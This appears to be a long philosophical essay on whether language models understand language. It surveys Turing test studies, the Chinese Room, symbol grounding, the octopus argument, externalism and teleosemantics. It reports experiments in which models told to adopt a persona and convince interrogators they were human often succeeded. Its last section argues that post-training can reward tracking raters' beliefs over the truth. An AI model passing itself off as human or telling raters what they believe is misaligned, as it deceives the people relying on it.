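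The systems that reached these scores differ from the GPT-3 of 2020 in more than size. An assistant can now run code to do a subtraction it might otherwise get wrong, which is similar to using a calculator, as Floridi and Chiriatti advised.

Even in GPT-3's day, answers to trick questions like the one about the shoe depended partly on the prompt. When Lacker asked GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit, it answered that there are three. Blunt notes that when the prompt included examples of replies such as "I don't know" or "That doesn't make sense", GPT-3 used them too, often in the right places. He suspects that it had learned from texts in which nearly every question receives an answer. Post-training makes such examples less necessary because it trains a model to treat what a user types as a request. This also removes the main cause of the story about the boy and the man.

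For current models, the best guide is what has happened to short reasoning tests in general. In a May 2026 newsletter titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that the next benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four features: being text-only, being quick, being easy to grade, and testing something that human experts do better than the models. To work as Floridi and Chiriatti intended, a set of shoe questions would need all four. People who look for odd questions that a particular model gets wrong will probably find some, but a handful of failures would be even weaker evidence about the model as a whole than they were in 2020.

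*A moral Turing test*, published by Google DeepMind, describes more careful experiments on moral questions. People read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall they did not prefer the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral cases they preferred the model's. They were also less likely to agree with a justification when they believed a model had written it, whether or not one had.

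These readers relied partly on length, typing errors, the use of "I" and words that suggest a weighing of costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save". So moral answers are reversible to some degree, but some of the clues are superficial. The experiments also involved justifying a choice in a dilemma, whereas the original ethics test involved giving an opinion about a group of people. A model could be good at justifying choices and still reproduce stereotypes when it gives opinions about groups.

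The shoe question was meant to stand in for the Turing test, and there is now much better evidence about the test itself. In an early experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA. They recognised real people as human only 67 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points more than GPT-4.

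Jones and Bergen (2026) compared language models with humans directly in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the full published version of the study in which GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from an online research platform. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators gave reasons for their choices. The published version adds an experiment with 205 more people in which every conversation lasted fifteen minutes.

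| System | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot pick out the human more reliably than by guessing. Turing's own standard was easier to meet, since it allowed interrogators to be right up to 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 met Turing's standard even when they were not told to adopt a persona, with interrogators identifying the human correctly 64 and 62 per cent of the time.

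The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 still received background information about the game and instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. Adding the persona doubled the model's success without changing its knowledge or reasoning power, which is a good reason to doubt that the test mainly measures intelligence, let alone understanding. The reasons interrogators gave for their decisions support this doubt. They cited the witness's writing style in 27 per cent of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

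Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike a witness seems, and that even this depends on what the interrogator expects of people and machines. Interrogators must guess the two probabilities in the formula, so if they think machines are always polite, a rude machine will fool them. But Jones and Bergen do not accept that the models won by superficial tricks alone. In each round a model had to seem more human than an actual person, and GPT-4.5 did so nearly three times in four.

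Machines can imitate people in areas other than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including word association, captioning pictures and predicting where a viewer will look. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, enough that nobody needs to argue from a single continuation. Overall, they found that the gap between people and AI systems is narrowing.

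### Why better answers do not refute the argument

These results don't show whether GPT-3 understood anything in 2020, because they come from later systems. A successor's score in mathematics doesn't change how GPT-3 handled the shoe question. Floridi and Chiriatti can also answer the results for the later systems, because they never took passing the Turing test as proof of intelligence.

In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) lays out three claims that cannot all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. Floridi and Chiriatti reject the first claim, so they can accept Jones and Bergen's results and still hold that current models do not think.

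Passing the test could be evidence of understanding without proving it. Rapaport describes the test as one of language use, which is a sign of understanding, which in turn is a sign of intelligence. If systems that understand language pass more often than systems that don't, then a pass makes understanding more likely, just as a sensible answer makes it more likely that the respondent is human. How much more likely depends on how easily a system without understanding could pass. Language models learn to reproduce human writing, so their humanlike conversation is weaker evidence than the same conversation from a machine not trained to imitate people. Floridi and Chiriatti could defend their position on these grounds, but they would have to show that a system can fully imitate human conversation without understanding it, which their example of a mowed lawn doesn't do.

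If a model passes the tests, Floridi and Chiriatti have only the argument from processing left. In a common version of that argument, critics say that a language model is really just stitching words together according to probabilities. Rapaport replies that a human brain, described at the same level, is really just firing neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that people mean what they say. His comparison shows that a low-level description of a system cannot by itself rule out understanding, though it doesn't show that language models understand. Floridi and Chiriatti also need to explain why a system that has learned only from text could not have learned what the words mean.

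## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Three earlier arguments could support Floridi and Chiriatti's assumption that a "syntactic (statistical) capacity to associate words" falls short of understanding. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get meaning from nothing but other symbols. In July 2020, four months before Floridi and Chiriatti's paper, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. Writers often cite the three together, but the arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

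### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discusses programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers know that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

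Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. A set of rules in English tells him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, or that the people outside call his symbols "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to people outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. His argument is roughly this:

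1. A computer running a program works on symbols by their shape alone.
2. In the room, Searle does everything the program requires and does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program does not make Searle understand Chinese, it does not make anything else understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

In Searle's words, the computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

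We can apply this to GPT-3 by replacing the rules with the network's 175 billion parameters. Searle would turn each token into numbers, do the multiplications and additions, and draw the next token. This takes about two operations per parameter, so at one operation a second he would need about 11,000 years for one token. The argument doesn't depend on his speed, but the length of the calculation is a reason to be wary of our intuitions about the example, since the whole calculation is much harder to picture than a man with a rulebook.

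The best-known objection, the systems reply, rejects step 3. It holds that the system as a whole understands Chinese, and that Searle is only one part of that system, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody thinks a processor understands stories by itself.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He infers that no part of him would understand it either. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's heart weighs less than a kilogram, though the man does not. Searle would need a further reason to think that understanding is different. He adds that the Chinese part of him would know only which squiggles follow which, whereas the English part knows that "hamburgers" refers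 to hamburgers. Defenders of the systems reply deny that the Chinese part would know only this.

Searle also complains that defenders of the systems reply have no evidence that the system understands except its good answers, and whether good answers show understanding is the question in dispute. He is right that the reply does not prove that the system understands, but to block his argument it only has to leave open the possibility that it does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a more modest lesson from the Chinese room, that anyone who thinks the system understands Chinese has to explain how it can when the part that handles the symbols does not.

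Searle's argument applies to camera input as well as text. Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside wouldn't know they came from a camera. If he is right, giving GPT-3 a camera would not help it understand. Someone who thinks GPT-3 lacks understanding because it was trained only on text therefore needs a different argument.

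### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, introduced the example of learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. He says this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions. He thinks those scholars succeeded because they already had a first language and experience of the world. Learning Chinese as a *first* language this way would be impossible, he says, and a computer that has only symbols is in this position.

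People can interpret the computer's symbols, just as they can read a book, but that interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad asks how a system could have meanings of its own. His main premise is that a chain of definitions has to end in something other than more symbols, though some words can be learned from definitions alone. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) explains that there is no endless regress if the reader already knows enough of the defining words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a striped horse.

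Harnad, unlike Searle, thought that sensors could solve the problem. He proposed that a system form internal copies of what reaches its senses and learn which features distinguish one category, such as horses, from others. The names of these categories become its basic symbols, from which it builds other symbols. He suggested using neural networks to learn the features, but did not count them as symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't combine by formal rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad criticized only symbolic AI, while Searle also criticized neural networks.

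GPT-3 is therefore not the kind of system that Harnad was criticising, but it also lacks the senses that his solution requires. Like the dictionary learner, it is trained only on text. It has far more text, though, including stories, instructions, arguments and conversations as well as definitions. Whether this helps depends on what a learner can infer about the world from how people write about it, which Harnad's example doesn't cover.

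### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. This is close to speaker meaning, discussed in the first section. They also describe a relation between expressions and their conventional, or linguistic, meanings. Both relations connect language to something outside it, and they argue that a system trained only on text can learn neither.

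In Bender and Koller's example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

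The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. Training text contains only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.

From these it follows that nobody can learn meaning from text alone, however much of it there is.

Bender and Koller give a second example to support premise 3. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what happens when the code runs. They say it would be absurd to expect the model to run a program correctly. They acknowledge colleagues' objection that programmers also publish tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They reply that a model could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

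It is not clear why developers would have to do this. If a test states that a function called "add" should return 595 when given 340 and 255, a network trained to predict the next token gets a smaller penalty if it can work out the 595. GPT-3 learned to subtract three-digit numbers through the same kind of training. Text can therefore contain both sides of a relation, but this works for Java because inputs and outputs can be written down. The case for learning what "coconut" refers to has to be less direct, since a coconut is not text.

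Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently thorough Turing test. They argued that people constantly have new things to say, so the system would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-3's arithmetic counts against this too, since memorisation can hardly explain it. A 2026 assistant will readily suggest what to do with the sticks, but this doesn't cleanly test their claim, because post-training uses people's judgements and many assistants also learn from images. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system with this extra information might learn some meaning, so their argument applies best to base models like the original GPT-3.

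They also point out that children don't learn a language from passive exposure. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and babies learning English can pick up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Learning seems to depend on the child and an adult attending to the same thing and both knowing it. This evidence gives premise 3 only limited support. Television shows things as well as words, so the children had a connection between language and the world but lacked someone to interact with. A method that fails for a child may also still work for a network with vastly more text.

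### What a network has to learn to predict text

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris suggested that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. Millière and Buckner quote the slogan that J. R. Firth gave it in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers later trained networks to predict which words appear near each other. These networks give each word a vector, a list of numbers that acts like a position on a map, and words with similar contexts end up close together. "Age" is near "epoch" and far from "coffee". In 2013 a system called Word2Vec showed that adding and subtracting the vectors could solve analogies:

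walking − walked + swam ≈ swimming

king − man + woman ≈ queen

The first analogy is about verb forms, so it could be a matter of grammar. The second depends on what kings and queens are.

There is reason to expect a good predictor of text to learn more than grammar, because prediction is connected to compression. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a program can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is GPT-3's training penalty, −ln *p*, in different units. Training a network to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text, and a text compresses well only if the model captures its regularities.

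Suppose the text is "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and the model has reached the last word. Grammar allows about 200 country names here, along with many other nouns. A model that spread its probability evenly over the countries would need about 7.6 bits to encode "Spain", while one that gave "Spain" a probability of 0.93 would need about 0.1. To get the lower figure, the model needs something that connects Madrid to Spain, which grammar does not provide. Similar reductions are possible when the next word depends on who wrote a book, what people do with umbrellas or what two three-digit numbers add up to. GPT-3 cannot store a separate entry for every possible passage, so training favours regularities that help with many passages at once.

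If "syntactic" means grammatical, Floridi and Chiriatti underestimate what GPT-3 learned. But patterns that go beyond grammar may still be only patterns in text. Bender and Koller accept that networks learn which words are similar and call this a weak reflection of meaning. They add that patterns in text can differ from patterns in the world. For instance, writers rarely mention that a dog has four legs, because nearly all dogs do.

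Translation is a harder case for Bender and Koller. By 2018 researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They could reply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. That reply is consistent, but it makes their position harder to test, because they could say the same about any other task a text-only model learned.

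### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the first premise of the octopus argument, Bender and Koller's assumption that a word's meaning depends on a link to things outside language. "Justice" has no obvious object to refer to, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" though nobody has ever seen one. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning.

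Even critics of language models give reasons to doubt that meaning is just reference. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, the psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) observe that if "dog" meant the set of all dogs, its meaning would change every time a dog was born or died, and would by now have nothing in common with its meaning thirty years ago.

Piantadosi and Hill prefer conceptual role semantics, a family of theories in which a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. For example, *f* = *ma* connects force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about it still have meaning.

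Their main example is "postage stamp". Stamps don't have to be the small pieces of printed paper with glue on the back that we all picture. A country could make them of glass, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use a scent. We would recognise all of these as stamps because they do the same job. Roughly, someone buys a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept of a stamp depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes when they do. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. On this view, a model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters so that the post office will deliver them has acquired an important part of the concept.

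The difficulty is that the same relations can fit different things. Suppose a model has learned that people attach an X to a Y so that a carrier will take the Y to its destination. X could be a stamp and Y a letter, or X could be a baggage tag and Y a suitcase.

| What the text includes | Stamp and letter | Baggage tag and suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| People attach an X to a Y before its journey | fits | fits |
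| A Y sometimes goes to the wrong city | fits | fits |
| People used to lick an X | fits | does not fit |
| Collectors keep albums of Xs | fits | does not fit |
| A Y often has socks in it | does not fit | fits |

More text soon separates the two, and GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text. But no amount of text can by itself determine what a word refers to, although Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relationships among concepts lets you determine this. Suppose there were a distant planet exactly like Earth, with its own post offices and people who write exactly the same sentences as we do. A network trained there would have the same parameters as one trained here, and its concepts would have the same relations to one another. Yet the word "stamp" seems to refer to their stamps when they write it and to ours when we do.

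The problem doesn't depend on imaginary planets. Take any one-to-one swap π of the things in the world, so that π(*a*) is the thing that replaces *a*. Let every name refer to the replacement of what it used to refer to. For every relation *R*, introduce a relation *R*′ such that

*R*′(π(*a*), π(*b*)) if and only if *R*(*a*, *b*)

and let the word for *R* now stand for *R*′. Every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. If we swap Madrid and Lisbon, for example, "Madrid" refers to Lisbon, and "is the capital of" stands for a strange relation that Lisbon has to Spain. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is still true. The pattern of true sentences therefore can't tell us which of the two readings is the right one.

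Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. "Stamp" would then have mostly the same meaning in the two planets' networks but refer to different things. They also think meaning comes in degrees. "Water" meant something before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and the discovery enriched the concept. In the same way, they say, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

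Other theories of this kind need more than relations between words. In inferentialism, a sentence gets its meaning from the inferences people may draw to and from it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism requires some interaction with the world. People say "this is a cat" when they see one, and what they hear about cats affects what they do. Lake and Murphy similarly hold that words lead to concepts, which are connected to perception and action. In their example, a woman says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog, and the listener infers that Fred needs food and a walk. A model could learn to make this inference from text. But "Watch out for the car!" should also make someone look for a car and jump out of its way, and text alone can't connect the word "car" to either action. Piantadosi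 and Hill agree that senses and the ability to act would bring models closer to human understanding.

Piantadosi and Hill also reject the third premise of the octopus argument, that a learner can't recover a relation from one side of it. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Human concepts produced the text on the web, so a network may be able to recover some of their structure from it. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, measurements of a single changing quantity are sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that varies in many dimensions. Piantadosi and Hill call text a low-dimensional "projection" of how people use concepts. Bender and Koller also describe the islanders' messages as a projection of what A and B intend to communicate, but they consider it hopeless to work back from the messages to the intentions.

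The mathematical result shows that such reconstruction is sometimes possible, but it doesn't show that it is possible for language. It also recovers only structure, which the two planets share. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who holds premise 3 as a general principle. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we cannot tell whether a model has meanings from its architecture, its training data or the task it was trained on. In their view, we need experiments that examine how its internal states relate to each other. If they are right, Floridi and Chiriatti were wrong to draw their conclusion from the fact that GPT-3 learned statistical patterns.

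### Is it still only syntax?

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard went further in 2022 and argued that machines can acquire both inferential and referential semantics. Inferential semantics covers relations between expressions, such as which words are synonyms and which sentences follow from others, while referential semantics covers what expressions stand for. Søgaard thought that training on text already produces inferential semantics, and he used an imaginary radio to show how a machine could also acquire referential semantics.

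The radio plays talk programmes and has a camera with a single pixel. From the contexts in which people use colour words, it builds a map on which "violet" is closer to "purple" than to "yellow". The camera provides a separate map of the colours themselves. If the two maps have nearly the same shape, the radio can align them to match each word to its colour, even though nobody has ever named a colour while showing it one. This requires the shape to be irregular. If all the colours were equally far apart, the maps would fit together in many ways, and the radio could not determine which was correct.

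Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reject both parts of Søgaard's view. They argue that relations between words have meaning for people because people use words, with intentions, to talk about reality. A written sentence keeps only a trace of these intentions, in the way its symbols are connected. A network models these connections, but only a human reader can restore the meaning. They therefore consider what Søgaard calls inferential semantics in a machine to be "just syntax". They compare him to someone who defines flying as moving in the air and then jumps up and down, shouting that he is flying. They also point out that theorem-proving programs draw valid inferences, yet nobody thinks these programs understand the formulas.

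The theorem provers show that drawing valid inferences isn't enough for understanding. But both sides accept that networks model relations such as synonymy, so their disagreement about inferential semantics is partly about what "syntax" means. If it means grammar, a network that links Madrid to Spain has learned more than syntax. If it also includes rules for inferring one sentence from another, much of what Søgaard calls inferential semantics counts as syntax. And in the broad sense common in the philosophy of mind, everything a computer does is syntax by definition, so calling it "only syntax" doesn't identify anything a computer can't do.

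The term "semantics" is no clearer. Searle, like Landgrebe and Smith, thinks it depends on something in a speaker's mind, while many other philosophers think meaning depends on how people use expressions in public. It is therefore better to ask about inference, reference and intention separately.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the radio would need a will, and so consciousness, to try to understand the world. They argue that machines will never have either, because nobody can model them mathematically. Søgaard does describe the radio as wanting to learn, but this isn't essential, since an ordinary program could line up the two maps. A simpler objection is that the radio has a camera. The example may show that a system can learn most of the connection between words and colours from text, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough.

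Søgaard's later paper, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies views by whether they attribute semantics to language models or to chatbots trained on feedback, which kind of semantics they attribute, and whether reference comes from causes inside or outside the system. This allows sixteen positions. Søgaard found people arguing for five of them and defends a sixth. Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of the researchers in the field who were surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

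### No guarantee, or no possibility?

Floridi and Chiriatti's argument depends on the claim that no system that works only by statistical patterns in text can understand it. This is much stronger than the claim that working this way does not guarantee understanding, since the weaker claim allows that some of these systems could still understand text.

Searle's conclusion is weaker than Harnad's, because he argues only that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding. He accepts that a digital computer can think, because people can think and a brain can also be described as running a program. He also believes that understanding requires a physical system with the same causal powers as a brain, which would probably rule out GPT-3, but he assumes this and the Chinese Room doesn't establish it. Harnad makes the stronger claim that a first language is impossible to learn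 from a dictionary. But he was writing about systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he didn't consider what a neural network might extract from billions of sentences.

Only Bender and Koller argue for the strong claim about systems like GPT-3. Their argument succeeds if meaning must include a link to something outside language and if nothing about that link can be inferred from text. Piantadosi and Hill give good reasons to doubt that either condition holds in general. The first condition is hard to deny for speaker meaning, since a speaker's intention is not part of the text, but it is much less plausible for the content of a concept such as "prime number".

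The example of the two planets also supports only the weaker claim. It shows that the relations inside a network don't determine what its words refer to, so two identical networks could be about different stamps, but it doesn't show that either network is about nothing. If something makes the difference between them, it must lie outside the networks. One obvious candidate is the source of their training text, which for GPT-3 was people who had bought stamps on Earth and stuck them on letters.

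## Can a model's words and internal states refer to things in the world?

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for it in the 1970s. The two planets with identical sentences about stamps are a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" is XYZ rather than H₂O. Even before modern chemistry, when nobody could have told the two liquids apart, the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

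Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the example of a logic student, Luke, to show how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

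In Kripke's account, someone names a person or thing, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Speakers far down the chain still refer to that person or thing, even if they are badly misinformed about it. Putnam added that we often defer to experts on what a word refers to. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

### The history of a word

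Mandelkern and Linzen contrast Luke's message with ant tracks that happen to spell out the same sentence in the sand. The tracks don't refer to Peano, because nothing connects them to him. A language model might learn from the sentence Luke read and then write that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. One reason to think the model's words don't refer either is that it receives only the forms of words, and forms don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have a history. Whoever wrote "Peano" got the name from someone else, and so on back to Peano. Luke can refer to Peano even though he can't trace this history either and would guess wrongly about where it leads.

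However, a word's history isn't enough to make someone's use of it refer. If a child cuts names out of a newspaper and pulls them from a hat, each name has a history that leads back to a person, but the child isn't making claims about any of them. Mandelkern and Linzen require that whoever produces the word belong to the language community in which it has that history. They don't claim to have shown that models belong, but they think appearances favour it because chatbots take part in conversation much as people do. They also consider two reasons for doubt.

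Members of a community may need to draw the usual inferences, for instance from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". That should not exclude language models, which are good at connections between words. A speaker may also need to *intend* a word to refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that this requires only an implicit intention to use the word as others do, and they leave open whether a model can have one. If speakers had to intend the word to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, Luke would be referring to Gödel. Nor can the requirement be a conscious decision to use the word as the community does, because small children could then not refer to anything.

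The argument is most vulnerable on whether a model intends to use words as people do. Training penalises a model for departing from the way people use "Peano", so the model tends to conform. But a tendency doesn't require an intention, since water tends to follow a river bed without intending to. Externalism doesn't settle the matter either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but defends a role for speakers' intentions, arguing that people can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature.

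Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most of us would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example is a good reply to the view that reference requires having seen or touched things. It is less helpful with the intention requirement, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and that may be why we accept that he refers to Peano.

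Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the model's words. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside the separate question of whether the model *itself* refers to Peano. The argument also gives different results for two kinds of hallucination. A model that credits Peano with Gödel's proof makes a false statement about a real man, as Luke did. If the model instead credits the proof to a mathematician it has made up, the name refers to nobody, because there is no one at the start of the chain.

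In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) disputes the inference from a word's history to its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose Ana won a raffle and Ben did not, because only Ana had bought a ticket. The ticket explains why she won rather than Ben, but buying one is not enough to win. Similarly, the history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without being what makes it refer at all. If so, Twin Earth shows which of two liquids a speaker refers to, given that the speaker refers to something, but whether a language model refers to anything is the point in dispute.

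Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who explain meaning mainly by what is in a speaker's mind. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, most clearly names like "Peano", but warn against extending it to language in general. In a standard internalist example, "the newspaper on the table has just sacked its editor", the newspaper is described as both a bundle of paper and a company. No single object in the world is both, so it is hard to say what a chain of uses would lead back to. Speakers understand the sentence because their concept of a newspaper links the two. For words like this, an internalist would ask whether a model has a suitable concept, which depends on what goes on inside it.

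### What makes an internal state about something

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière posted the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023 and published the final one in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which compute with vectors. They ask whether a model's internal vectors can be about anything outside language, regardless of how people interpret its output. If some can, then outputs that depend on them are meaningful too. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything.

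They find five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | "Madrid" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations | "football" and the feel of kicking one |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of a conversation | checking which Madrid someone means |
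| Epistemic | a word and stored information | a disease and its entry in a medical database |

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's solution was sensorimotor, but linking the word "football" to a mental image of a football connects one representation to another. It doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a football.

Their explanation comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories about how states of animals' brains represent things. A state has to meet two conditions:

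1. It carries information about something in the world.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

Tree rings meet only the first condition. They carry information about a tree's age, but that isn't why trees have them. Certain cells in a frog fire when a fly passes, and the frog strikes with its tongue. Frogs with these cells ate better and left more offspring, so the cells have the *function* of indicating flies. If they fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly. The second condition makes error possible, because a state can be wrong only if it has a function.

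Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most of us know about enriched uranium. We have never been near any, but our thoughts refer to it because we learned of it from others. For the second condition, their argument relies mainly on post-training that rewards accurate answers.

### A worked example

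Suppose two internal states affect a model's answer when someone asks for the capital of Australia. One, *f*, reflects how often a city comes up in writing about its country. The other, *g*, reflects whether texts describe the city as the seat of government. Real networks are far messier, and all the numbers here are invented. The score for each city is

score = *a* × *f* + *b* × *g*

where *a* and *b* are parameters that training can change. If Sydney and Canberra are the only candidates, the formula from the first section, with temperature 1, turns the scores into probabilities.

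| City | *f* | *g* | Probability before post-training (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | Probability after post-training (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Before post-training, the model usually answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, because people write about Sydney more. Post-training rewards "Canberra", which lowers *a* and raises *b*. Questions about Spain would not have this effect, because Madrid is both the capital and a much-discussed city. Training on Australia, Turkey and Canada can distinguish which of the two internal states is more useful for answering correctly, because their capitals are not their most discussed cities.

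The state *g* now has more influence because it carries information about which city is the capital. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it therefore has the function of carrying that information and refers to something outside language. If *g* is high for Auckland, it misrepresents Auckland as the capital of New Zealand. The state can have this function even if the model is not very accurate, just as a frog can have a fly detector even if it often strikes at pellets.

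The GPT-3 that Floridi and Chiriatti tested had no such post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument for base models, based on the link between prediction and compression. Keeping track of a situation is often more efficient than memorising the many ways to describe it, so training may select states because they track the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this happens in limited domains at most, and their best evidence comes from small models trained on board-game moves.

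### Truth or approval?

Post-training based on people's ratings rewards the model for answers the raters approve of. If the raters had all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same procedure would have strengthened *f*. So it is not obvious whether training selected *g* for tracking capitals or for tracking what raters believe to be capitals.

The truth and the raters' beliefs usually coincide, but suppose the raters are right about 97 countries out of 100. A state that tracked the truth would be rewarded for 97 answers and one that tracked the raters' beliefs for all 100, so training favours tracking the raters' beliefs where the two differ. Critics of teleosemantics have long raised a similar problem about the frog, whose cells might have the function of indicating flies or just small dark moving things. But a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food, whereas a model that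 repeats a rater's mistake gets the full reward.

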